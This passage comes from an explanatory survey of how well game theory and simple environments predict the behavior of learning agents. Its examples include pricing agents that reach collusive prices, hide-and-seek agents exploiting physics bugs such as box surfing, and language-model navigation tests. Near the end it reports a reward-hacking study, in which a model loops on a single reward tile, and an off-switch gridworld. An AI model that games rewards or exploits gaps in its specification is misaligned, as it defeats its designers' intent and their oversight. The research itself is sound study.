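Shared interests don't guarantee stability either. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, modeled a large population that repeatedly chooses between two roads, each with a cost proportional to its traffic. Suppose the costs are equal when a share b of drivers takes the first road. If the drivers have no memory loss, the share x on that road changes from one day to the next according to

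new x = x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

where a measures how strongly the population reacts to differences in cost. With b at 0.4, the equilibrium is stable only if a is below about 8.3. In one of the cases they simulated, a is 35 and 20% of drivers start on the first road. The next day 99.6% take it, then almost nobody, then 22%. The pattern never settles, but the average over the first three days is already 40%.

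With a memory loss of 0.5, the same population ends up alternating between two values. It still does not settle at the equilibrium, but the next day's traffic is predictable.

In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025), Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues modeled drivers who learn at different speeds. They proved that the long-run average share of drivers on each road still converges to its equilibrium value, even when daily traffic is chaotic. An individual driver's average use of each road may not converge. The average delay across all drivers is also higher than at equilibrium, so a planner who relied on the equilibrium would underestimate it.

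### Reading the cycles from the payoff matrix

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a warning sign in the payoff matrix itself. They imagined players who take turns and always give the best reply to the opponent's last move. Such players end up either at a pure equilibrium or in a cycle. Here is a small example:

| | Left | Center | Right |
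|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Column's best reply to Top is Center, Row's best reply to Center is Middle, Column's best reply to Middle is Left, and Row's best reply to Left is Top, so these four moves form a cycle. Bottom and Right are best replies to each other, so they form a pure equilibrium.

Let C be the number of each player's moves that belong to cycles, and n₁ the number of pure equilibria. The cycle share is

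F = C / (C + n₁)

In this game, the share of starts that lead to the cycle is 2 / (2 + 1), or 2/3. We can check this by trying every start. If Column moves first, play enters the cycle when Row is at Top or Middle and reaches the equilibrium when Row is at Bottom. If Row moves first, play enters the cycle when Column is at Left or Center and reaches the equilibrium when Column is at Right.

In larger games, F is only an estimate of the fraction of starts that lead to a cycle, because some moves belong to neither a cycle nor an equilibrium. If each player had a fourth move of this kind, F would still be 2/3, but the true fraction would be 3/4 if the best replies to both new moves led into the cycle, and 1/2 if they led to the equilibrium.

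Pangallo and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player and simulated six learning rules from 100 starting points each. The rules ranged from reinforcing successful moves to anticipating the opponent's next adjustment. For each rule, they grouped games with the same numbers and lengths of cycles and compared the cycle share, F, with how often play failed to settle. The cycle share accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation between groups under every rule (weighted R-squared above 0.75).

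This is a strong result for a number that doesn't depend on how the players learn, but it doesn't give the exact chance of convergence in a particular game. On average, any two of the learning rules converged together only about 60% of the time. When play failed to settle, it was usually chaotic and did not closely follow the best-reply cycle.

Near-ties cause some of the errors. If we raise Column's payoff for Top and Right from 0 to 2.9, all the best replies stay the same, and so does F. But Column now loses only 0.1 by answering Top with Right, so a slightly inaccurate learner may try it. Row's best reply is then Bottom, which brings both players to the equilibrium. When Pangallo and colleagues removed near-ties by setting the payoff of every best reply to 1 and every other payoff to 0, the correlation rose close to 1 for all but one of the rules.

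The exception was fictitious play, in which each player plays the best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. It often settles on mixed equilibria, which F leaves out. The small game above has a mixed equilibrium in which Row splits its moves evenly between Top and Middle, and Column between Left and Center.

### How common are cycles?

Cycles are more common in games where players have many moves and opposed interests. Pangallo and colleagues found at least one cycle in 97.3% of random games with 10 moves per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7. Among games with 30 moves per player and uncorrelated payoffs, 84% had at least one cycle, 36% had no pure equilibrium, and the average cycle share was 0.70.

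These results seem to conflict with those of Galla and Farmer, who found that play settled most easily when interests were opposed. The formula for matching pennies suggests that the results differ because the effect of competition depends on β, which measures how strongly the players react. With β at 0.01, as in Galla and Farmer's simulations, even slight memory loss brings opposed players to their mixed equilibrium. When β is above 1, no amount of memory loss makes matching pennies settle. Pangallo and colleagues' main version of the same learning rule sets β to the square root of the number of moves, which is 1.41 for a game with two moves.

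Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, derived how many cycles to expect in several kinds of random game with n moves per player. The last column counts a pure equilibrium as the shortest possible cycle:

| Kind of game | Average number of pure equilibria, n = 10 | Average number of cycles, large n |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated payoffs | 1 | ½ ln n |
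| Symmetric (same payoffs if the players swap roles) | 1.9 | ¾ ln n |
| Zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) | 0.0001 | ½ ln n |
| Common interest (identical payoffs) | 5.3 | about n/2, all pure equilibria |

A forecaster who knows only that a large game is zero-sum can be almost certain that it has no pure equilibrium. If the players have identical payoffs, best replies always lead to a pure equilibrium, but there are so many that the forecaster has to predict which one the players will reach. In the other three kinds of game, the number of cycles grows slowly, only doubling when the number of available moves is squared. The longest cycle typically involves a number of moves proportional to the square root of the number available, so some cycles take a long time to repeat.

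Karelas and colleagues also review a result showing that a small change in how players choose moves can determine whether they reach an equilibrium. In large random games with a pure equilibrium, players usually fail to reach it if they always choose the best reply, but usually succeed if they accept any move that improves their payoff.

### Pricing agents

The shops at the start of this section come from a market like the one in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), where Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning agents set prices against each other in a simulation. Their working paper specifies constant costs and "logit" demand, a standard formula in which a lower price attracts more customers but not all of them.

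For example, suppose that each product costs 1 to make and that a shop's share of 100 customers is

e^(4(2 − own price)) / (e^(4(2 − own price)) + e^(4(2 − rival's price)) + 1)

where the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. At a price of about 1.47, neither shop can gain by changing its price alone. At about 1.92, their combined profit is highest. These prices give the 22 and 34 in the shops' payoff matrix.

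Calvano and colleagues found that the agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. This also happened when the number of firms changed or when the firms differed in costs or demand. The researchers attributed the high prices to punishment, in which an agent responds to a rival's price cut by charging low prices for a while, and then both gradually return to high prices.

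The forecast applies to a single round, but these agents meet repeatedly and can react to earlier prices, so high prices don't contradict it. Suppose each shop charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price forever after. A shop that undercuts earns 37 once and 22 in every later round, while a shop that stays high earns 34 in every round. Staying high is at least as good if the discount factor is 0.2 or more. Always charging the low price is also an equilibrium, so the rules of the repeated game allow both outcomes.

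Researchers now dispute whether punishment explains what the agents learned. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the high prices, then switched off learning and tested the trained agents. The punishments deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximizing agent would choose. The high prices lasted because the agents never tried the profitable cuts. Coordination fell by 80% when agents from separate training runs were paired, because the agents had learned habits that worked mainly with their original partners.

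The prices agents reach also depend on the information they learn from. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reviews a comparison of two versions of Q-learning that don't remember past prices and so can't punish rivals. Agents with full feedback, which learn after each round what every price would have earned, reached competitive prices. Agents with partial feedback, which learn only what their own price earned, made statistical mistakes and ended with higher prices.

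The shops show how such a mistake can arise. With full feedback, a shop sees that the low price would have earned more in every round, whatever its rival did. With partial feedback, it compares the average profit it earned at each price. If both shops tend to change prices together, the high price looks better, averaging 34 against 22 for the low price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes an extreme case from earlier research. Two copies of a learning program that made no random choices had identical internal states after two rounds, and they always chose the same price from the third round on. The paper also shows that firms can reach high prices just by fitting a faulty model of demand and choosing the price that looks most profitable.

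Even when agents learn to punish, how long they take depends on the learning method. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a Q-learning agent can't learn to collude while its rival sets prices at random, because a random rival doesn't punish price cuts. A more advanced class of algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster in the same kind of market, but only in some runs.

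*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Either punishment or mistaken learning could explain this, since each can arise when two algorithms adapt to one another.

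## Which group behaviors in simple simulated worlds could be foreseen, and which surprised their designers?

In a payoff matrix, a player competes or cooperates by choosing a row, but in a simulated world the same choice takes many steps that an agent has to learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied this difference with two gridworld games, Gathering and Wolfpack, each with two agents that learned independently with DQN.

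### Apples and wolves

In Gathering, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a fixed time. Hits earn no reward directly, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the other agent is gone.

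A rough calculation shows that firing at a rival gains an agent apples when they grow slowly, but not when they grow quickly. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps. If one apple grows at every step, both agents can pick at full speed, and removing one gains the other nothing. If one apple grows every four steps, an agent gets one every eight steps when it shares and one every four when it is alone. Removing the rival for 25 steps then gains the agent about three extra apples, while it loses less than one by spending five steps aiming.

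Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long removed agents stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps. The agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removals were long. Agents with a higher discount factor also fired more, which makes sense because the extra apples come later. When apples were very abundant, even these agents did not learn to fire.

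In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger for a joint capture than for a solitary one. As the researchers expected, joint captures became more common when the radius or the bonus for capturing together was larger. But these settings did not determine how the wolves cooperated. Sometimes they met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

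The researchers also measured payoff matrices for both games by pairing agents that had learned to be cooperative or uncooperative. Both games produced many prisoner's dilemmas, the type of game the two shops play, although Wolfpack produced other types too. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Someone who knew only that both games were prisoner's dilemmas would not have predicted these opposite effects.

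Leibo and colleagues explain this by the skill each behavior requires. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone, so in each game the larger network was better at learning the harder behavior. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, but a forecaster could have reached it beforehand by asking which behavior was harder to learn, something the payoff matrix doesn't show.

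### Twelve agents and one stock of apples

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve DQN agents in a similar world where apples grow back only near other apples. The chance that an apple reappears at an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two cells:

| Apples nearby | Chance per step | Average wait |
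|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Once agents pick every apple in an area, none grow back there before the episode ends. Each agent gains from the apples it picks, but picking slows regrowth for all of them. Economic theory predicts that the agents will overharvest, an outcome known as the tragedy of the commons. A single agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably.

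With twelve agents, training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked the apples they found, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so efficient that they exhausted the stock about halfway through an episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

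The recovery came from fighting. These agents also had a beam that put anyone it hit out of the game for 25 steps. Early in training they learned not to use it, because it brought no benefit. When apples ran short, they learned to use it against competitors, and later they also used it when apples were more plentiful. Agents who are out of the game pick no apples, so if each agent spent half its time out, twelve would put no more pressure on the stock than six. With the beam disabled, harvesting remained much less sustainable.

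Theory had predicted the collapse, but Perolat and colleagues had not built the recovery into their model. They note that standard game theory can't generate predictions for an environment this complex, though they could still use simulations to analyze the agents' incentives. After 3,000 episodes, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that didn't, however many others used it. Everyone would therefore use it at equilibrium, although the average return was highest when seven agents did not use it.

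The map's layout also affected how evenly the apples were shared. Where walls divided the apples into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out of a region collected far more than the rest. On one such map the others caught up later, but on another, where one region had faster regrowth, they never did. On maps with several entrances or no walls, an early lead brought no lasting advantage. A forecaster could expect single entrances to produce inequality, since one entrance is easier to guard than several. But the same rules apply to all twelve agents, so a forecaster could not tell from the rules which one would come out ahead.

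### More agents in larger worlds

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested 19 combinations of grid size and agent density, with 50 seeds each. Agents on a square grid, 8 to 32 cells wide, had to reach a single goal. Each agent lost 0.005 per step and gained 1 on arrival, and a trial succeeded only if every agent arrived.

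Agents on small, sparsely populated grids succeeded reliably and learned stably. At high densities, success fell almost to zero. Between these extremes, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed during training. For example, 16 agents on a 16 by 16 grid settled into coordinated behavior, but 18 agents on a 24 by 24 grid did not, although each had twice as much space.

Yamaguchi attributes the instability to the agents' effect on one another's learning. All the agents shared one network, and its input included a number identifying each agent. Without these numbers, learning errors stayed low and success no longer depended on density, but the coordinated regime disappeared.

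Some of the decline in large worlds may come from defining success as every agent arriving. At the lowest density, an 8 by 8 grid has 2 agents and a 32 by 32 grid has 32. If each agent independently arrived 95% of the time on both grids, all of them would arrive in 90% of trials on the small grid but only 19% on the large one. Episodes also end once the total reward reaches 0.8 per agent, which in a large group can happen before the last agents arrive. The experiment therefore supports predicting that success will become rarer as worlds grow and fill up, but it is weaker evidence for a sharp transition between regimes.

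### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In all these worlds, the designers had at least listed the behaviors they wanted to measure. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the agents also behaved in ways the designers had not listed. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

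Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team earned rewards. After that, hiders got a reward of 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers got the opposite. Agents also lost 10 if they went too far outside the arena. Agents got no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

The agents learned with PPO through self-play, so each team's opponents improved along with it. They went through six stages:

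| Stage | New behavior | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | – |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders barricade themselves with boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defense | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the fort | 380 million |
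| 6. Surf defense | Hiders lock the boxes as well before they build | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also reports that the first four strategies did not surprise the team. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defense to be the last stage because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool, and they would have appeared to be right for the next 270 million episodes.

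Box surfing works in four steps:

1. A seeker drags an unlocked box to one of the locked ramps. The ramp can't move, but the seeker can still climb it.
2. It climbs the ramp and steps onto the box, which is too high to climb from the floor.
3. It grabs the box it is standing on, which binds the two together.
4. It moves toward the fort. The simulator applies the force of the move to the agent whether or not the agent is touching the ground, so the box moves with it.

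In the sixth stage, the hiders learned to lock the boxes, but their average reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking them all. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes during the preparation phase than single hiders did.

### Why nobody foresaw box surfing

The designers had written both rules that make surfing possible, one for moving and one for grabbing. Anyone who wondered whether a seeker could drag a box while standing on it could have found out with a short test. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote about strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported". As with the lagoon in CoastRunners, the specification allowed the behavior, but nobody had worked out the consequences.

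The four strategies that the team found unsurprising would also work with real boxes and ramps, but surfing would not, because a person standing on a box can't drag it across the floor. The designers seem to have based their expectations on ordinary physics, while the agents learned from the physics in the code. Dharna and colleagues describe a general problem of this kind, in which designers leave some constraints out of the code because a human player would respect them anyway.

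Knowing that surfing was possible would still not have been enough to predict it. Seekers have little use for surfing while there is a free ramp near the fort. Surfing becomes worth learning only after hiders start locking the ramps far away, which they do only because seekers have used them. A forecaster who worked out the seekers' best response to the first forts would probably have found ramp use and stopped there. Predicting surfing would also have required working out the hiders' response to ramp use, and then the seekers' response to that.

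The rules stayed the same, but each new strategy gave the other team a new task. Researchers call such a sequence of tasks an autocurriculum. Unlike a best-reply cycle, this sequence did not return to its starting point, because hiders who locked the boxes continued to lock the ramps.

Baker and colleagues compared self-play with a method that rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. When the state included only the boxes' positions, agents trained with this method moved boxes a great deal. They moved them substantially less when the state also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents observed. The designer using this method has to choose which features count, and that choice makes much of the agent's behavior predictable. Self-play made boxes useful to the agents without such a choice, so the designers had less basis for predicting what agents would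 do.

Some outsiders were less impressed. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, asked Quanta Magazine whether the result was surprising, given that AI systems had already invented strategies in Dota and StarCraft. But someone can expect self-play to produce an unforeseen strategy, as he did, without being able to predict which one.

### Running away and other exploits

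The team encountered a simpler surprise before the six-stage experiment, in early versions where the arena had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and always won. According to Packt Hub's summary of the work, endless running happened only "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The two accounts may describe different versions of the world.

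The hiders' exploit of running away endlessly would have been easy to predict. They have a head start of 96 steps, so if both teams run at the same speed on an endless plane, the seekers never catch up. The designers added walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. Hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall and out of the game. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp and launch themselves upward. Predicting these tricks would have required detailed knowledge of how the physics engine handles collisions.

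### What the stages depended on

The rules did not guarantee that the agents would get through all six stages. Progress also depended on training settings such as the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update of the network. With the default of 64,000 short stretches of play, the agents needed 132 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defense, somewhat more than the table's 110 million. With half that batch size, they needed only slightly more episodes. With 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach ramp defense in the episodes allotted.

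During training, Baker and colleagues let PPO's value-estimating network see objects hidden from the agents. When the network lacked that information, agents trained with the same amount of compute never got past using ramps. Someone who watched only one of these runs would have concluded that the game had three stages.

The number of stages also depended on how varied the arenas were. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one agent and there were always seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, agents reached four stages when team sizes varied and only two when each team had one agent. In some of the two-stage versions, hiders learned to run away using a box as a movable shield.

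Other variants changed the rules in ways that made behavior possible to predict. In a simpler arena with one room, agents could not lock the ramp, so hiders pulled it into the room before they blocked the doors. When hiders could earn extra reward by eating food in the center while out of sight, they built their fort around the food.

Small differences in the environment could still change the outcome. In another version, each piece of food disappeared when a hider ate it, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square was a fifth as wide as the arena, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after about 45 billion steps of experience. At a sixth of the width, they needed only 15 billion. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The larger fort may have been a worse strategy at that size, or too hard to learn.

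The clearest failure of prediction came in a game about protecting food. Two seekers earned a reward of 3 for each of the 50 pellets they collected, and three hiders lost the same amount. Before the seekers could move, the hiders had 100 steps to prepare, using seven long boxes. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. After about 70 billion steps of experience, the hiders had learned to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in during the preparation phase, which the researchers call "completely surprising to us".

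In hindsight, the geometry favors the hiders' solution. The food covered a square two-thirds as wide as the arena, while two long boxes were enough to close off a corner. The frozen seekers could not act, but they could still be pushed. The designers were thinking about how to enclose the food, but the reward depended only on keeping seekers and food apart.

### Players who already know what a ramp is for

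*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao et al., 2026) returned to hide-and-seek using a pretrained model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to play one hider and one seeker, who took turns. The agents saw the arena only as first-person video and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each agent reviewed its attempts and added notes for the next round to its own "playbook", which began empty.

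The hider built a shelter from panels by round 4, and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. These behaviors took at most 20 and 50 games, compared with about 25 million and 100 million episodes in 2019. Chi and colleagues caution against treating the ratio as a measure of efficiency, because the earlier agents had to learn from scratch how objects move, while the new ones already had a general idea of tools and barriers and mainly had to learn to use them in this world. For example, when one seeker's leap fell short, it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

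The study reports a single run whose milestones end with ramp use, so it doesn't show whether such agents would discover box surfing, where knowledge of real boxes might not help. The model's training data may also have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. If so, the reappearance of forts and ramps reflects both the game's rules and what people have written about it.

### Would the same stages come in the same order again?

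Baker and colleagues ran their main experiment with three seeds and describe the same sequence of stages for all three. Even if 63% of runs took a different course, three runs would all follow this sequence about one time in 20.

The strategies also limit the order in which they can appear. Hiders have no reason to move the ramps away until seekers use them, and seekers have no reason to use ramps until there are forts. A forecaster who already had the list of six strategies could therefore put them in order without running the simulation. The sequence could still stop at different points or skip a stage. For instance, hiders that happened to lock every object from the beginning would never face a surfing seeker.

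Later experiments found a similar order of behaviors. In *AgentGarten*, players built shelters before they used ramps. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a different training method in the one-room arena, and ramp use was again the third stage to appear. In the 2019 study, agents with separate networks still went through all six stages, but more slowly.

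The pace and number of stages vary much more. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), a small study with drones as seekers, trained hiders for 3.3 million steps, equivalent to fewer than 14,000 games of the original length. The hiders learned to block openings when the researchers started with easier levels and gradually made them harder, but their rewards did not increase when training started at full difficulty.

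In other kinds of competition, separate runs can become more alike over time. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside the memory of a simulated computer. Over many rounds of adversarial evolution, the programs became better all-rounders, and programs from independent runs behaved more and more alike. Someone who had watched a few runs could forecast the general style of the next, even if they could not have derived that style from the rules of Core War.

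## Does a simple environment still predict behavior when the agent is a language model?

Most gridworld agents start from random weights, so whatever they learn about keys, boxes or coins comes from the task. A language model trains on a huge amount of text before it sees the task, and it brings habits and associations that the specification doesn't mention. These sometimes make its behavior easier to predict. The hide-and-seek players in *AgentGarten*, for example, used shelters and ramps much as a person would expect. But these habits and associations can also make a model do things that the task doesn't reward.

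A language model may depart from the best policy because it lacks the skill to find it, because an association from its training leads it to choose a different action, or because it has read what other agents did. Each cause leads to a different prediction. A lack of skill should matter mainly in hard tasks, but a strong association can matter even in very easy ones.

### Shortest paths in a fully visible grid

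*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received the full layout of a grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and had six wall densities, from no walls to a maze without loops. Each combination of size and density had ten grids, and the model ran ten times on each grid.

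The model made optimal moves 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. All its moves were optimal in grids without walls, but only 67% were in the densest mazes. The scoring explains part of this drop as walls are added. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lie on a shortest path, so random guessing would score close to 50%. In a maze without loops, only one does, so guessing would score 25%.

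Small error rates add up over a path. If mistakes were independent, the model would make ten moves without a mistake in 76% of runs on the smallest grids but only 9% on the largest. A forecaster who solves a large maze can therefore expect most of the model's moves to be optimal, but not the whole path.

The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures, so the model's success didn't depend noticeably on which way the maze faced. But the test could miss some directional biases, because a model that always went up when up and right were equally good could score the same before and after a rotation.

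### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, the task was easier and the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, because the model handled the harder version with the door perfectly. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt also explained what keys and doors are, which may have strengthened the effect. Both figures may include some accidents, since the agent picks up any key it walks over and a wrong move can lead toward one by chance.

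In another test, two paths to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The specification doesn't determine which of two tied paths an agent will take, but someone who knows how people treat keys in games could have guessed the more common one. That association can improve a forecast when paths are tied, though it makes the forecast worse when the best path avoids the key.

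### What the probes found

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The better probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly. On average, it located the agent and the goal to within two cells of their true positions, but it missed many walls.

On average, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been optimal moves in the reconstructed grid. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map rather than the lack of a goal. But a forecaster who has the true grid can predict the model's moves better by solving that grid than by solving the reconstructed one, because the moves were optimal about 87% of the time in the true grid and 82.5% of the time in the reconstruction.

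The researchers used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about it, and 42% of the time before. It got the first five moves right only about 7% of the time, far less often than the predictors that had access to MuZero's explicit plans in Sokoban. Editing the activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so they could not establish which of these representations cause a move.

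### When part of the map is hidden

Arghal and colleagues chose visible grids partly because models did poorly in hidden ones. When the map appeared only as the agent explored it, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and walked toward known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but still headed for dead ends and backtracked needlessly. It focused on the next step and neglected what it had already tried.

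*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on three maps of 19 by 21 cells, where each move revealed the 5 by 5 area around the agent. GPT-5 reached the goal every time. Without examples in its prompt, it averaged 26, 48 and 32 steps on the three maps, while the shortest paths took 26, 25 and 24. Some of the extra steps are unavoidable, because an agent that can't see the whole map has to explore.

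Many of the weaker models tended to move up or right. When their task was to explore the whole map, they got stuck in corners, sometimes for more than 100 steps. On the easiest map, six of the nine models revealed less of the map than random moves did. Nothing in the task favors up or right, so a forecaster could learn of this tendency only by watching the models. The layout's apparent difficulty did not reliably predict behavior either. GPT-5 mini never reached the goal on the medium map but always did on the hard one.

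Weaker models can also fail in very small mazes. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), none of the four models tested did better than a random walk in mazes of 5 by 4 cells or larger.

### Noise, hidden rules and a changing world

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses small grids that are unreliable as well as partly hidden. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the nearest cells, some of the symbols it sees are wrong, and its moves sometimes fail. Special tiles follow an undisclosed rule. They may turn into a key if the agent has plenty of energy, or into a hazard if it has little and another hazard is nearby. Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the agent is put in a new place every 50. After 100 steps, its actions become less reliable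 or more costly.

The table gives the percentage of 50 episodes that each model won:

| Model | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the top four models changes with grid size, but with 50 episodes the margin of error is up to 14 points either way, so chance could explain most of these changes. Luck also affects which models can win, because a layout normally starts with two keys in place and the third has to come from a special tile or a hidden cell.

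The researchers then tested each disturbance alone at different strengths. GPT-5.2 did much worse when a small or moderate share of cells was hidden, while Gemini 3 Pro's performance held up. Gemini 3 Flash's performance collapsed when hazards spread quickly. Some disturbances seemed to help. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best with moderate noise, and GPT-5.2 won almost every episode when it was teleported every ten steps.

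These patterns come from only five episodes per setting. A model with a 60% chance of winning each episode has about an 8% chance of winning all five and about a 9% chance of winning at most one, so peaks and dips are likely even where the disturbance has no effect.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tried to predict each agent's wins and losses by fitting a simple statistical model to nine numbers describing each episode, such as the noise level and the distance to the door. The models were right about 60% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 59% to 71% of the time for the four better agents in the main runs, although the models also covered the single-disturbance runs, where failure may have been less common.

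### Familiar keys and unfamiliar switches

Newer models navigate much better, which makes the effects of prior associations easier to see. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) compares five models on 50 mazes between 8 by 8 and 14 by 14 cells. The models received the mazes as images, along with the goal and their six available actions, but no explanation of what the objects did. Some mazes had doors that open with a key, and others had gates that open when the agent stands on a switch and uses the "toggle" action.

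GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without switches, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7. Neither solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch. Both solved mazes that required more than 75 actions, so distance wasn't the obstacle. Path length explained less than 2% of the variation in their progress, compared with 21% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 hit a wall in 82% of its attempts to move forward, and Opus 5.5 in 2%.

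Both newer models treated the unfamiliar objects like familiar ones. Astra tried 63 times to pick up a switch and 66 times to open a gate by toggling it like a door, which has no effect. It never toggled a switch while standing on it, which would have opened the gate. Choosing at random among the six actions there would have worked one time in six.

Opus 5.5 made the same mistakes and also had trouble picking up keys. In these mazes, an agent has to stand on a key to pick it up, but in standard MiniGrid it picks up the key from the next cell. Opus 5.5 tried from the next cell 570 times and from the key's own cell 7 times. All eight of its failures in mazes without switches ended with it repeatedly trying to pick up a key from the next cell. A forecaster who knew only standard MiniGrid's rules would have predicted these failures better than one who knew only the rules of these mazes.

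The setting was intentionally hard. On 15 other mazes, three older models won 27 of 45 episodes when given both a picture and a text description of the current state, but only 5 with the picture alone. The study also covers only one unfamiliar mechanism, so the switch's appearance may have contributed to the failures.

Models can differ even more when the prompt doesn't state a goal. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds with no stated goal. On the boat-racing track, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, while GPT-5 mini ended up stepping back and forth onto a single arrow tile. GPT-5 mini also earned less visible reward, an average of 9.4 compared with Qwen's 24.1, so visible reward doesn't explain its choice.

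In the off-switch environment, the same Qwen3 model scored well on the hidden safety measure by accident. It mistook the letter "I", which marks the interruption cell, for an item to collect and walked into it. A forecaster who concluded from the score that the model accepts being switched off could mispredict its behavior if the cell had a different label.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

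An association such as the pull of a key produces similar mistakes in run after run. Other mistakes change from one run to the next, even with the same model and task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error varies in this way. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

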